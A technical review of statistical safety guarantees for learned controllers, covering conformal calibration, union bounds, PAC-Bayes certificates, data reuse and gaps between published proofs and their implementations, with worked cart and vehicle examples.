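*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) compares marginal and training-conditional calibration in simulation. A car had to keep a safe distance from the one ahead for ten time steps with a probability of 80%, for at least 85% of calibration datasets. Each of the 10,000 trials calibrated the controller with 10,000 accelerations of the car ahead and then simulated 1,000 steps. The controller reached the 80% target in 52.23% of trials with marginal calibration and in 99.97% with training-conditional calibration. Under training-conditional calibration, it had to allow for average braking of 2.10 m/s² by the car ahead, compared with 1.56 m/s² under marginal calibration.

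A method that meets its target only on average should give a result near one half, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration data. Over 1,000 steps, chance alone moves the observed share of safe ten-step windows by about four percentage points, while differences between calibration sets of this size move the true share by only about one. The 99.97% is also higher than necessary because Lee and colleagues used the Hoeffding formula, which raised the target coverage per step by 1.4 percentage points. The exact sum would have raised it by about 0.3.

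Their independence assumption is also strong. The simulation draws a new acceleration for the car ahead every hundredth of a second, so the ten steps last a tenth of a second. A real driver who brakes hard keeps braking for much longer than that. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't directly cover such dependence over time.

### Does conformal prediction estimate a failure rate?

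In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that several papers on safe control have misread the training-conditional guarantee. Their argument concerns scores that record only whether a run failed, and they explain it with two calibration runs.

In the cart example, a run scores 1 if it ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the true collision rate. At the setting Coppola and Mazo examine, the conformal method predicts "no collision" for the next run unless both calibration runs ended in a collision. In that case it predicts "collision or no collision", which is always right but uninformative. A theorem Vladimir Vovk published in 2012 guarantees that, for any number E chosen beforehand, with probability at least E² over the calibration runs, the prediction is right for at least a fraction 1 − E of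 new runs.

Suppose E = 90%, so the confidence is 81%, and the true collision rate is 95%. The prediction "no collision" is right in only 5% of new runs, less than the required 10%. The empty prediction is right in every run, and the method makes it with probability 0.95² ≈ 90%. The theorem therefore holds, but only because the method makes the empty prediction so often.

Now suppose one calibration run ends in a collision and the other doesn't. The method predicts "no collision", but this doesn't justify 81% confidence that the collision rate is at most 90%. The true rate is 95%, so the interval from 0 to 90% can't contain it, however often the engineer repeats the experiment. Coppola and Mazo conclude that the theorem describes how often a prediction set contains the next score and doesn't estimate the failure rate. They recommend methods such as Clopper-Pearson for estimating that rate.

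A simulation of the example covered 99 values of E, with true rates slightly above and below each one. Each case used 50,000 pairs of calibration runs, and each resulting prediction was tested on 50,000 new samples. When the true rate was just above E, the method reached the required coverage only when it made the empty prediction.

They name three lines of work that they consider incorrect:

- Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use simulations to check sets of starting states that a neural network has classified as safe. Coppola and Mazo add that Vovk's theorem requires the significance level and E to be fixed in advance, whereas Lin and Bansal let them depend on the calibration outcome.
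- A 2024 paper by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal builds on that framework for systems whose equations are unknown, and so has the same problem.
- Vincent and colleagues derive a conformal bound and relate it to the Clopper-Pearson interval for success-or-failure scores. Coppola and Mazo say that their example disproves this connection.

The warning is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. Suppose the engineer reports "at most 90%" when the method predicts "no collision", and "at most 100%" when it makes the empty prediction. This report is true exactly when the prediction set has the required coverage, so Vovk's theorem makes it true with probability at least 81%, whatever the collision rate is. If the rate is 95%, the report is false in 9.75% of repetitions, which is within the 19% the theorem allows. The report therefore meets Coppola and Mazo's definition of a valid confidence interval.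 The conclusion mistakenly assumes that the engineer reports "at most 90%" in every repetition, when the report changes with the data.

Clopper-Pearson behaves in the same way. At 81% confidence, its upper limit is exactly 90% after one collision in two runs and 100% after two. It therefore covers a true collision rate of 95% only when the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

Lin and Bansal's conformal argument has a gap, as the objection about fixing numbers in advance points out, but their formula is still valid. They fix the confidence at 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ and calculate ε from the number of failures, using the same binomial sum as Clopper-Pearson, which is valid for an observed number of failures. The connection that Vincent and colleagues draw also holds. Neither group seems to have published a reply or a correction.

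Later papers handle this point differently. Paccagnan and colleagues give the two formulas side by side and specify that the conformal rank must be fixed in advance, while the test formula uses the observed failures. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) instead set the conformal level from the number of failures k in N simulations, then state that the controller's safety probability follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution.

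A finished controller has one fixed safety probability, which has no distribution unless a prior is assumed. The Beta distribution from conformal prediction describes how coverage varies across repeated calibration sets when the rank is fixed. For k violations in N trials, the 5% quantile of Beta(N − k, k + 1) equals the Clopper-Pearson lower limit at 95% confidence, so it is still a valid lower bound on the safety probability. In one test, a controller that combined several learned models had violations in 2 of 50 simulated overtaking manoeuvres. The quantile is 87.9%, so the violation rate is at most 12.1% with 95% confidence, about three times the observed 4%.

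### One score per step or one per run

Many planners need an error bound for every step of a run. To get one with conformal prediction, an engineer can either calibrate each step separately and combine the results with a union bound, or score each run by its largest error at any step.

For 50 steps and a total failure probability of 10%, the union bound allows each step a failure probability of 0.2%. A finite margin then needs at least 499 calibration runs, compared with 9 for a single score per run. How the margins compare depends on how the errors are related. If each step's error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the union bound gives a margin of about 5.8 cm. A single score gives 5.7 cm if the errors are independent, but 2.6 cm if a run's error is the same at all 50 steps, as with a constant offset in the brakes. The single score accounts for the relation between errors because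 each calibration run contains it.

A plain maximum works badly when errors grow during a run. If the error is typically 2 cm at the first step and 20 cm at the last, the last steps determine nearly every score, and the early steps get a far wider margin than they need. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, who consider the union bound overly conservative, therefore use a weighted maximum:

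$$s = \max(w_1 s_1, \dots, w_T s_T)$$

If the calibrated limit on s is C, the margin at step t is C/w_t, so a large weight on an early step makes that step's margin narrow. The engineer has to choose the weights using runs outside the calibration set. Otherwise the weights would suit the calibration runs better than the new one, and the runs would no longer be exchangeable.

### Starting points that always fail

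A violation rate is an average over whatever varied between the test runs, usually including the starting state. Suppose one of the warehouse's 50 loading bays has an oil patch, and every cart that starts there hits the wall. If carts use all the bays equally and nothing else goes wrong, the violation rate is 2%. A guarantee of "at most 5%" is then true, even though the violation rate for carts starting at the oily bay is 100%.

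In Lin and Bansal's example, three simulated cars must avoid each other. There are no random disturbances, so their controller either always succeeds or always fails from a given starting state. The violation rate is therefore the share of starting states that always fail. Accepting some failures in the sample let Lin and Bansal enlarge the verified set from a volume of 0.56 to 0.81, but it lowered the guaranteed safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%. The remaining 0.026% is an upper limit on the share of starting states from which a collision is certain, rather than a small risk that every starting state shares, and the method doesn't reveal which states those are.

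With 50 bays, the engineer can test each one. Showing that a bay's violation rate is below 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a violation. If all 50 statements must hold together with 95% confidence, each bay needs 688 such runs, for a total of 34,400. With a continuous range of starts, no start is tested twice, and a bad start can lie between two good ones.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) studies the corresponding problem for predictions about individuals, such as how far a particular patient's blood pressure will fall. Lindemann and colleagues report that no method can guarantee coverage for each input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs.

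Knowledge of the dynamics is another such assumption. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) assume that the engineer knows the system's equations but not how its disturbances are distributed. They use sampled disturbances to certify a safety probability for each starting state. Their formula places "for all x" outside the confidence statement, so the confidence applies to each starting state separately. If the confidence is 95%, at least 95% of datasets give a correct certificate for any one starting state chosen before the data are drawn, but the share that give correct certificates for all starting states at once may be lower.

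### Bounds that adjust during a run

When the surroundings change during operation, old calibration runs may no longer resemble new ones. Adaptive conformal inference responds by widening the bound after each error that exceeds it and narrowing it after each one that doesn't. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use it for robots that plan with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot's cameras will show in a compressed form. The method adjusts the level α_t that determines the width of the bound:

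$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err_t is 1 if the error at step t exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of such steps, and λ is the step size. A lower α_t means a wider bound. After T steps, the share of bad steps differs from α by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}$$

This guarantee holds for any sequence of errors, even if they aren't exchangeable or random. If α_t falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite and the next step can't be bad. If α_t rises above one, no error satisfies the bound and the next step must be bad. The level therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Since each bad step lowers it and each good step raises it, good and bad steps must occur in nearly the right proportion.

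With α = 5%, λ = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, at most 7% of steps, or 70, are bad. Those 70 could be consecutive or all occur close to the wall. The guarantee also doesn't require the bounds to be useful, because a method that made the bound infinite at 95% of steps and impossible to satisfy at the other 5% would meet the target.

Cao and Bansal prevent infinite bounds by setting a maximum width, which they calibrate with one score per run. Their theorem adds the resulting tolerance to the share of bad steps. If the tolerance is also 5%, the example's limit rises from 7% to 12%, and this limit holds only at the calibration's confidence level. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Their safety filter detected the growing prediction errors and steered the car away from an obstacle. With the filters they compared it with, the car collided.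 The theorem alone could not have ruled out a collision, because a single bad step next to the obstacle may cause one.

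## Using the same data again

A test on held-out runs certifies one controller, and the engineer must finish that controller before looking at the runs. Engineers usually compare several candidates on the same runs, and they often keep changing the winner after it has passed. Either practice can make a 95% certificate false far more than 5% of the time.

### Picking the best of 20

Suppose the engineer has recorded the starting positions and draughts of 299 cart runs, and has a simulator accurate enough to replay them with any controller. A controller with no violations in the 299 runs gets a certificate that its violation rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The engineer tries 20 candidates, each with a true violation rate of exactly 1%. None of them deserves the certificate, but each has a 5% chance of getting it. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one candidate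 passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

and the engineer will naturally choose one that passed.

The candidates share their test runs, so their outcomes aren't independent. How much this lowers the chance of a false certificate depends on which draughts defeat which controllers. If the same draughts defeat all 20, the candidates pass or fail together, and the chance is only 5%. If half of each candidate's failures come from draughts that defeat all of them and half from draughts that defeat only that one, the chance is 22%. If no draught defeats more than one candidate, the chance is 64% again.

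The simplest remedy is to choose a candidate with one set of runs and certify it with another. The winner then needs 299 new runs without a violation, and the engineer may test only the winner. If the engineer tests the runner-up when the winner fails, and then the next candidate, and so on, the chance of a false certification is 64% again. New runs for every candidate don't lower it, because the 64% was already calculated for independent tests.

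The engineer can also test all 20 candidates on the same runs and allow each a failure probability of δ/20, or 0.25%. By the union bound, the chance of any false certificate is then at most 5%, however the outcomes are related. Certifying a candidate now takes 597 runs without a violation instead of 299. The required number grows slowly with the number of candidates, to 986 runs for a thousand and 1,673 for a million.

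Dividing δ works if the engineer fixes the list of candidates before the test. It also works if the engineer learns only "pass" or "fail", designs a new candidate after each failure and stops at the first pass. The engineer then designs each new candidate knowing only that the earlier ones failed, so the 20 candidates are in effect fixed in advance. But if the engineer watches recordings of the failed runs and repairs the controller for those draughts, the next candidate depends on the test data in detail, and 20 is no longer the right number to divide by.

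In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout for this situation. The engineer sees only a program's answers about the held-out runs. For each new controller, the program compares the violation rate on the training runs with the rate on the held-out runs. If the two agree to within a slightly randomised tolerance, the program returns the training rate, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out runs. Otherwise it returns the held-out rate with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the engineer needs new data.

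The number of held-out runs this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget, but it also grows with the inverse square of the desired accuracy. For an accuracy of one percentage point, that last factor alone is 10,000, so the method suits large datasets better than a few hundred cart runs.

### Bounds that charge for selection

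PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") build the price of selection into the formula. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a prior P over controllers. Afterwards the engineer may choose any distribution Q over controllers. In the version by McAllester that Paccagnan and colleagues describe, with probability at least 1 − δ over N test runs, every Q satisfies

$$\text{risk}(Q) \le \text{observed risk}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

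The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much Q differs from P. If P gives 20 candidates equal weight and Q puts all its weight on the selected one, KL is ln 20. Adding ln 20 to ln(1/δ) gives ln(20/δ), so the effect on the bound is the same as dividing δ by 20.

An engineer can also use an unequal prior, for example by giving half the weight to a favourite candidate and splitting the rest evenly among the other 19, and then divide δ in the same proportions. In the test without violations, the favourite then needs 368 runs instead of 597, and each of the others needs 661.

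For a short list of finished controllers, PAC-Bayes has no advantage over counting the candidates. After 597 runs without a violation, McAllester's bound limits the violation rate to 9.1%, and a tighter version by Langford, Seeger and Maurer limits it to 1.6%, compared with 1% from the plain test. PAC-Bayes is more useful when the candidates form a continuous family and so can't be counted.

In *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, Herceg (2026) studies such a family for linear systems with known dynamics and normally distributed disturbances. The bound holds for all Q at once, so the engineer can search for the Q with the lowest bound. PAC-Bayes normally certifies a controller drawn at random from Q, which few engineers would want to install. Herceg uses the convexity of the cost to transfer the certificate to the average of Q, with an extra term in the bound. The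 certificate limits the expected cost of a run, such as the squared distance from a target, but doesn't directly limit how often the machine breaks a constraint.

Pick-to-Learn, which builds a design from a short list of the recorded runs, uses all the data for both design and certification. It might look like a student marking their own exam, and a rough version of the argument shows why it is legitimate. Suppose the order of the list doesn't matter. Once someone names the k runs on the list, the design is fixed and the other N − k runs are an honest test. The only problem is that the data chose the list, so the engineer applies a union bound over all the lists there could have been:

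$$\binom{N}{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{N-k} \le \frac{\delta}{N}$$

Dividing δ by N accounts for not knowing k beforehand. With 1,000 runs, a list of ten and δ = 5%, this gives a violation rate of at most 6.2%, compared with 2.2% from the exact theorem. An engineer who tries 20 versions of the procedure and keeps the best has to divide δ by 20, which raises the exact theorem's limit only from 2.2% to about 2.7%.

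Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with conformal prediction on an oscillator with a random starting state. Each method used 2,000 simulated final states to construct a region meant to contain most future ones. Pick-to-Learn's upper bound on the share of future states falling outside its region averaged 3.4%, with 99% confidence. For conformal prediction, the researchers tried nine ways of splitting the data into training and calibration runs and kept the smallest region with a comparable bound. They note that this selection lowers the confidence from 99% to 91%, but they did not correct for it, which favored conformal prediction. Its typical region was still larger, with an area of 0.410 compared with 0.362 for Pick-to-Learn.

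### When the controller changes the errors

Calibration runs can go out of date even if the brakes, floor and draughts stay the same. The error bound determines the safety margin, which changes how the controller drives. The cart then visits different states, where the model may be wrong by different amounts, so the old error bound may no longer hold. If the engineer recalibrates, the margin and the driving change again.

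A conformal bound has this problem because it covers only the errors in runs like the calibration runs, while a GP bound that covers every state and command at once doesn't have it.

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the effect is total. (A CBF, or control barrier function, limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set.) The model predicts that the state x changes at a rate equal to the command u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u. States with x ≥ 0 are safe, and each run starts at a random x between 0 and 1.

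During calibration the command is always −0.3. The true x grows, so every run is safe, and in 90% of runs the model's error never exceeds 1.34. The engineer then installs a controller designed to tolerate any error up to 1.34. Its command is 1.34 − 0.5x, which pushes x away from the edge in the model but towards it in reality, and every run leaves the safe set. The share of runs whose error stays within the bound drops from 90% to zero.

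The proof that fails here assumes that the calibration runs and the new run come from the same controller. Most engineers would notice a model as extreme as this one, which has the direction of a command wrong, but they would rely on the same proof with a better model.

### A margin that allows for its own effect

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) had proposed a repair in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, where the errors are those of a pedestrian forecast and the pedestrian reacts to the car. The controller works in episodes. In each one it makes a number of runs with a fixed margin r, and the engineer computes a new calibrated error limit q from them. The next margin has to satisfy

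$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{new}} - r|$$

where κ limits how much the errors can grow for each centimetre by which the margin changes. Suppose the cart has a margin of 20 cm, the calibrated limit is 8 cm and κ is 0.5. The smallest permitted new margin is 12 cm, because a change of 8 cm can add at most 4 cm to the errors. If the engineer had gone straight to 8 cm, the change of 12 cm could have raised the errors to 14 cm. If the calibrated limit is again 8 cm in the next episode, the margin can fall to 9.3 cm.

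If the calibrated limit is larger than the current margin, the margin has to grow. This works only if κ is below 1, because otherwise the errors may grow as fast as the margin. The theorem that the margins converge requires κ to be below 1/3.

The weak point is κ, which comes from slope limits on the true system, the model and the controller. Its formula grows exponentially with the length of the run. An engineer can estimate part of κ from data, but must then add that estimate's failure probability to δ. Conformal prediction was attractive because it needed no slope limit, but this repair requires one.

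In the pedestrian simulation, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deliberately used a forecast that ignored the pedestrian's movement away from the car. They ran 1,000 simulations per episode and aimed for 90% coverage. With the repair, coverage stayed at the target while the margin shrank and settled near 0.78. When they recalibrated in every episode but left out the κ term, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered once the margin stopped changing.

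The 2026 paper applies the method to the errors of a learned model. In one test, a simulated vehicle crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, with 200 calibration runs in each of 20 episodes. The target was again 90%:

| Method | Runs with errors within the bound | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate without the κ term | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrate with the κ term | 99.8% | 100% |

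An engineer who counted only collisions would have seen no difference between the three.

In another test in the 2025 paper, the calibration doesn't justify the claimed guarantee. A quadcopter had to avoid five others, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrated a 90% error limit for each of the five, then used the largest as a common margin "so that safety holds simultaneously for all agents". But each forecast may fail in a different 10% of runs, so the union bound guarantees only 50% for all five together. Calibrating on each run's largest error among the five would guarantee 90%. In the simulation, coverage still stayed above 90%.

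### Limiting the shift or reweighting the data

*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) limits how much the distribution of errors can change instead of how much each error can grow. It measures this change by the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. If the distance is at most 4%, the engineer can still get 90% coverage by calibrating for 94%. If it could be 10% or more, no finite margin is enough.

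To keep the distance small, they divide the possible situations, including the planned commands, into regions and calibrate each region separately. Within a region, the distance is at most a slope limit times the region's diameter. Small regions therefore need less correction, but they also contain fewer calibration cases, and each region needs at least 16 to get a finite margin for a 94% target. The theorem also applies to one region at a time, while the planner searches across regions for a plan with a low objective value. The planner may tend to pick regions whose error bound came out too small by chance, which would repeat the problem with the 20 candidates.

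Reweighting requires no slope limit, but the engineer has to know how likely each controller is to choose each action. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) combines reweighting with a limit on the policy update. Suppose the cart's current controller, which is known to be safe enough, brakes hard in 10% of runs and gently in 90%. A new controller would brake hard in 60% of runs. In 100 recorded runs of the current controller, two of the 90 gentle stops and one of the 10 hard stops broke a constraint.

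1. Each recorded hard stop gets a weight of 60/10 = 6 and each gentle stop a weight of 40/90 = 0.44, so that the old runs represent the new controller.
2. The engineer adds one imaginary run with the largest weight and assumes that it is a violation. The estimated violation rate is then 12.2%.
3. If the tolerance is 8%, the new controller is too risky. The engineer therefore caps the ratio of new to old probabilities, for example at 2. This reduces hard braking from 60% to 20% and leaves gentle braking at 40%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they become 33% and 67%.
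4. With the weights for this compromise, the estimate is 7.9%, which is acceptable.

The method raises the cap from a very low value and stops before the estimate first exceeds the tolerance. Prinster and colleagues explain that picking the most aggressive controller that looks safe would favour estimates that are too low. Their theorem includes an extra term to account for the search, which depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one recorded run were different.

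The theorem limits the average risk over situations and calibration datasets. It requires exact weights, which are too slow to compute after many rounds, so the experiments use approximations. In a test on designing sequences of symbols, more than 80% of proposals soon broke the constraints without the method. With it, the share that broke them followed the chosen tolerance. Tolerances somewhat above 60% led to better designs than no limit, probably because fewer trials were wasted.

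Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, replace the average with a high-probability guarantee. For a finite list of candidate policies, they estimate how far below the true risk the worst of the risk estimates could be, and add that amount to every estimate. The system may then use any policy whose adjusted estimate is still acceptable, or a known safe policy if there is none. This is a less conservative version of the δ/20 idea because it accounts for how the estimates are related. However, the theorem holds only in the limit of many rounds, and only for each round separately.

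A still weaker guarantee limits only the share of bad steps. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) consider a trial in which a new treatment shouldn't do much worse than the standard one would have done for the same patient. Nobody observes that second outcome, so they bound it with conformal prediction. They reweight the calibration data if the trial's patients differ from those in the data, for example because they are older. A feedback rule makes the search more cautious after each violation, as in adaptive conformal inference. The guarantee limits only how many patients do worse than allowed, for example to ten in 1,000.

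| Work | Main assumptions | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2025) | Slope limits; a safe first margin | All steps of a run, one episode at a time |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) | Slope limits | All steps of a run, one episode at a time |
| Wang and colleagues | Slope limit on the error distribution | Each step separately |
| Prinster and colleagues | A safe policy; known action probabilities | Average risk in one round |
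| Guo and colleagues | The same, and a finite list of policies | One round at a time, after many rounds |
| Avery and colleagues | Correct weights | Share of bad steps over a whole trial |

### Recalibrating 20 times

None of these guarantees covers all episodes at once with high probability. In the maze, each recalibration has a 5% chance of producing a bad margin, one that more than 10% of runs in the next episode would exceed. Twenty episodes involve 19 recalibrations. By the union bound, the chance that at least one margin is bad is at most 19 × 5% = 95%, so the chance that all of them are good is only guaranteed to be at least 5%. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues subtract a sum of this kind in their theorem on whether the margins settle down, but their safety theorem covers only a single episode.

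With the exact binomial sum and 200 calibration runs, covering all 20 episodes raises the calibrated limit only from the 188th smallest error (δ = 5%) to the 192nd (δ = 0.25%). The simpler Hoeffding formula in the two papers requires the 198th even at 5%, and at 0.25% it gives no finite limit with fewer than 300 runs.

If the episodes continue indefinitely, the engineer can give the jth recalibration a share of 6δ/(π²j²), as in the GP bounds. The minimum number of runs for a finite limit then rises from 34 at the first recalibration to 121 at the hundredth.

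The machine also runs during calibration, so even with a good margin, an episode with 200 calibration runs may include 20 in which the guarantee doesn't rule out a collision.

An engineer who cares only about the final controller doesn't have to add up each episode's chance of a bad margin. Each episode has its own new calibration runs, so the last margin is good with 95% confidence even if earlier ones were bad. But this applies only if the engineer decided beforehand which episode would be the last. If the engineer looks back over all 20 and installs the controller with the narrowest margin, the certificate requires all the margins to be good at once, so the engineer has to add up the chances for all 20 episodes.

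## Claims that go beyond the theorem

Even with fresh data and a correct proof, a safety guarantee doesn't cover a controller that differs from the one in the proof. The best-documented difference is in the scaling factor β. Researchers prove safety for a β calculated from a norm bound, the noise level and δ, but then run their experiments with a constant such as 2.

### One β in the proof, another in the code

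Fiedler et al. reviewed SafeOpt and its variants in 2024 and found that every implementation they knew of used a shortcut like this. Berkenkamp et al. (2016) and Turchetta et al. (2016) set β to 2, Helwa et al. (2019) and Baumann et al. (2021) set it to 3, and Sukhija et al. (2022) set it to 4. The original SafeOpt paper doesn't report its exact settings, but Fiedler et al. infer from its descriptions that it also used a heuristic.

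Most practical applications still set β to 2 or 3, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026). The paper reviews the field to which SafeOpt belongs, including 110 studies on real hardware.

For the cart's six runs, β = 2 doesn't correspond to any failure probability. With a norm limit of 1, Abbasi-Yadkori's formula gives β = 1 + √3.2 = 2.8, which is larger than 2, even at δ = 100%, where the bound guarantees nothing. In a 2025 summary for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues conclude that with constants like β = 2, "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost".

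A bound can still hold without the guarantee, since a theorem's β can be larger than necessary. Fiedler and colleagues therefore tested β = 2 directly. They generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and drew 10,000 datasets for each, with 100 noisy measurements per dataset. The regression used the correct kernel and length scale. On average, a function violated the bound somewhere for 2,727 of its 10,000 datasets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

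The β = 2 bound failed in 27% of datasets on average, but the rate varied widely between functions. If every function had the same failure rate, chance alone would give the number of failures per function a standard deviation of about 45. The largest possible standard deviation with this average is about 4,450, which would require the bound to fail in every dataset for some functions and in none for the others. The measured value is close to that maximum, which implies that the bound failed in fewer than 20% or more than 80% of datasets for at least 70 of the 100 functions. An engineer has only one unknown function, so the average is a poor guide to how often the bound will fail for it.

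The test's design probably explains this split. Fiedler and colleagues describe drawing the data's inputs between 0 and 1 but checking the bound at inputs between −2 and 2. Far from the data, μ is near zero and σ is near the kernel's amplitude. If that amplitude is 1, the bound there allows function values from −2 to 2. A function that goes beyond this range far from the data breaks the bound in all 10,000 datasets, whatever the noise.

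False bounds also led to unsafe choices. On one function, SafeOpt with β = 2 tried an unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With a β valid for δ = 1%, none of 10,000 runs did. Such a β has to exceed 10 because the norm alone is 10.

The 28.6% rate is probably not typical, because the function appears to be the one that had the highest violation rate when the norm limit was too low. But a theorem for fixed functions covers every function within the norm limit, so a high violation rate on one of them is enough to show that β = 2 doesn't provide the theorem's guarantee.

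### No failures in 48 rollouts

SafeMPC, whose theorem covers all steps of a run together, has the same gap. In the experiments, Koller and colleagues fix β at 2 because the theoretical value "can be conservative", following an earlier paper that did the same. They give no δ for these experiments, so a reader can't tell which failure probability to compare the results with.

In their main test, a simulated cart balances a pole while driving from −2 to a goal at 2.6, on a rail that ends at 3.0. The pole must not hit the floor. Each repetition consists of eight rollouts of 50 steps, and the controller updates its model after each one. Six repetitions make 48 rollouts. The baseline plans with approximate per-step probabilities and has no plan for returning to a safe region. The percentages that Koller and colleagues report correspond to these counts:

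| Steps planned ahead for performance | Baseline failures | SafeMPC failures | Final cost, baseline | Final cost, SafeMPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 9 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 153 | 163 |

The comparison is good evidence that planning a way back prevents crashes, but much weaker evidence for any particular safety probability. Even if the 48 rollouts were independent, having no failures would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6%.

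The eight rollouts in a repetition aren't independent, because each one adds measurements to the model that controls the next. If the error bound is false in one rollout, it may well be false in the others too. The probability in SafeMPC's theorem applies to the whole learning process, and the experiment repeats that process only six times for each setting. If six independent repetitions all succeed, the upper bound on the failure probability is still 39%, at 95% confidence. To support a claim of 95% safety at the same confidence, Koller and colleagues would have needed 59 repetitions without a failure.

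In the first row, SafeMPC may hardly have approached the end of the rail. The cost is the sum of squared distances to the goal. The printed formula multiplies this sum by 0.1, but then a cart that stayed on the rail would have a cost of at most 810. The reported values make more sense without that factor, and a cart that never moves would then have a cost of 1,079. A controller that stays near its starting point avoids crashes whether or not its error bound is true. The last row is a better test because SafeMPC had no failures there and reached nearly the same cost as the baseline.

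### Approximations that the proof leaves out

Koller and colleagues acknowledge several other differences between their code and their proof. For example, the size of each ellipsoid depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix problem, and the code approximates this eigenvalue with a fixed number of iterations. They find the approximation accurate enough in practice, but such iterations usually approach the eigenvalue from below, so stopping early would make the ellipsoids slightly too small.

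The code also limits the GP to 150 measurements and keeps the most informative ones. The time-uniform bound covers a model fitted to all the measurements so far. Its proof doesn't cover dropping an early measurement because of where the controller measured later, since noise in the early measurement may have influenced those later locations.

The paper also points out that updating the model only once per rollout requires a β that holds for more inputs at a time. This requirement applies to the theorem, but it has no effect on code that always sets β to 2.

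Reinforcement learning papers often prove a guarantee for one kind of model and then use another. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* derives its guarantee "under regularity conditions" for a controller that enforces the constraints on a finite set of sampled models. For high-dimensional problems, it replaces the sampled models with a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks trained separately. The networks may disagree where data are scarce, which is useful to a cautious planner, but the proof doesn't extend to the ensemble unless someone also shows that the ensemble covers the true system.

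Sometimes an experiment shows that the error bound isn't what keeps the system safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) compares β = 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a simulated musculoskeletal model. Performance was similar for all five values, and safety became slightly worse, if anything, as β grew. Setting β = 0 removes the margin βσ that allows for model error, so if that margin had been preventing violations, there should have been more of them at β = 0. In this task β is a tuning parameter with little effect, and the results don't support a safety claim based on its value.

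### "Guarantees safety" in the abstract

An abstract has little room for conditions, and omitting them can change what "safe" means. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a reinforcement learning method called SOOPER and states that it "guarantees safety throughout learning".

SOOPER starts with a cautious policy that is already known to be safe enough. At each step, the method adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches a budget d, the cautious policy takes over. The theorem assumes normally distributed noise, known slope limits, a known norm limit and a calibrated model. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode satisfies

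$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

where c is the cost of a step and γ the discount factor. Like any limit on expected cost, this doesn't rule out violations. If a violation costs 1, γ is 0.99 and d is 5, every run could violate the constraint in each of its first five steps.

Wendl and colleagues assume that their cautious policy is safe enough with probability at least 1 − δ. If that policy can fail independently of the learned error bound, the union bound guarantees only that the whole method is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

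Wendl and colleagues' list of contributions is more accurate than their abstract because it includes "with high probability" and mentions regularity assumptions. But they also write that their experiments "validate our theoretical guarantees in practice". The experiments use neural networks, whereas the theorem requires a known norm limit and a proven error bound. Good results show that SOOPER works on those tasks, but they can't validate the theorem because nobody has shown that its conditions hold there.

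A summary of a theorem can also omit its probability. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) proves a list of properties that hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. One is that the algorithm "guarantees safety for the unknown system (1) at all times". This is correct within the list, where the probability applies to every item, but the discussion after the theorem mentions "feasibility and safety guarantees" without the probability. A literature review that quoted the safety item alone would present a probabilistic result as an absolute one.

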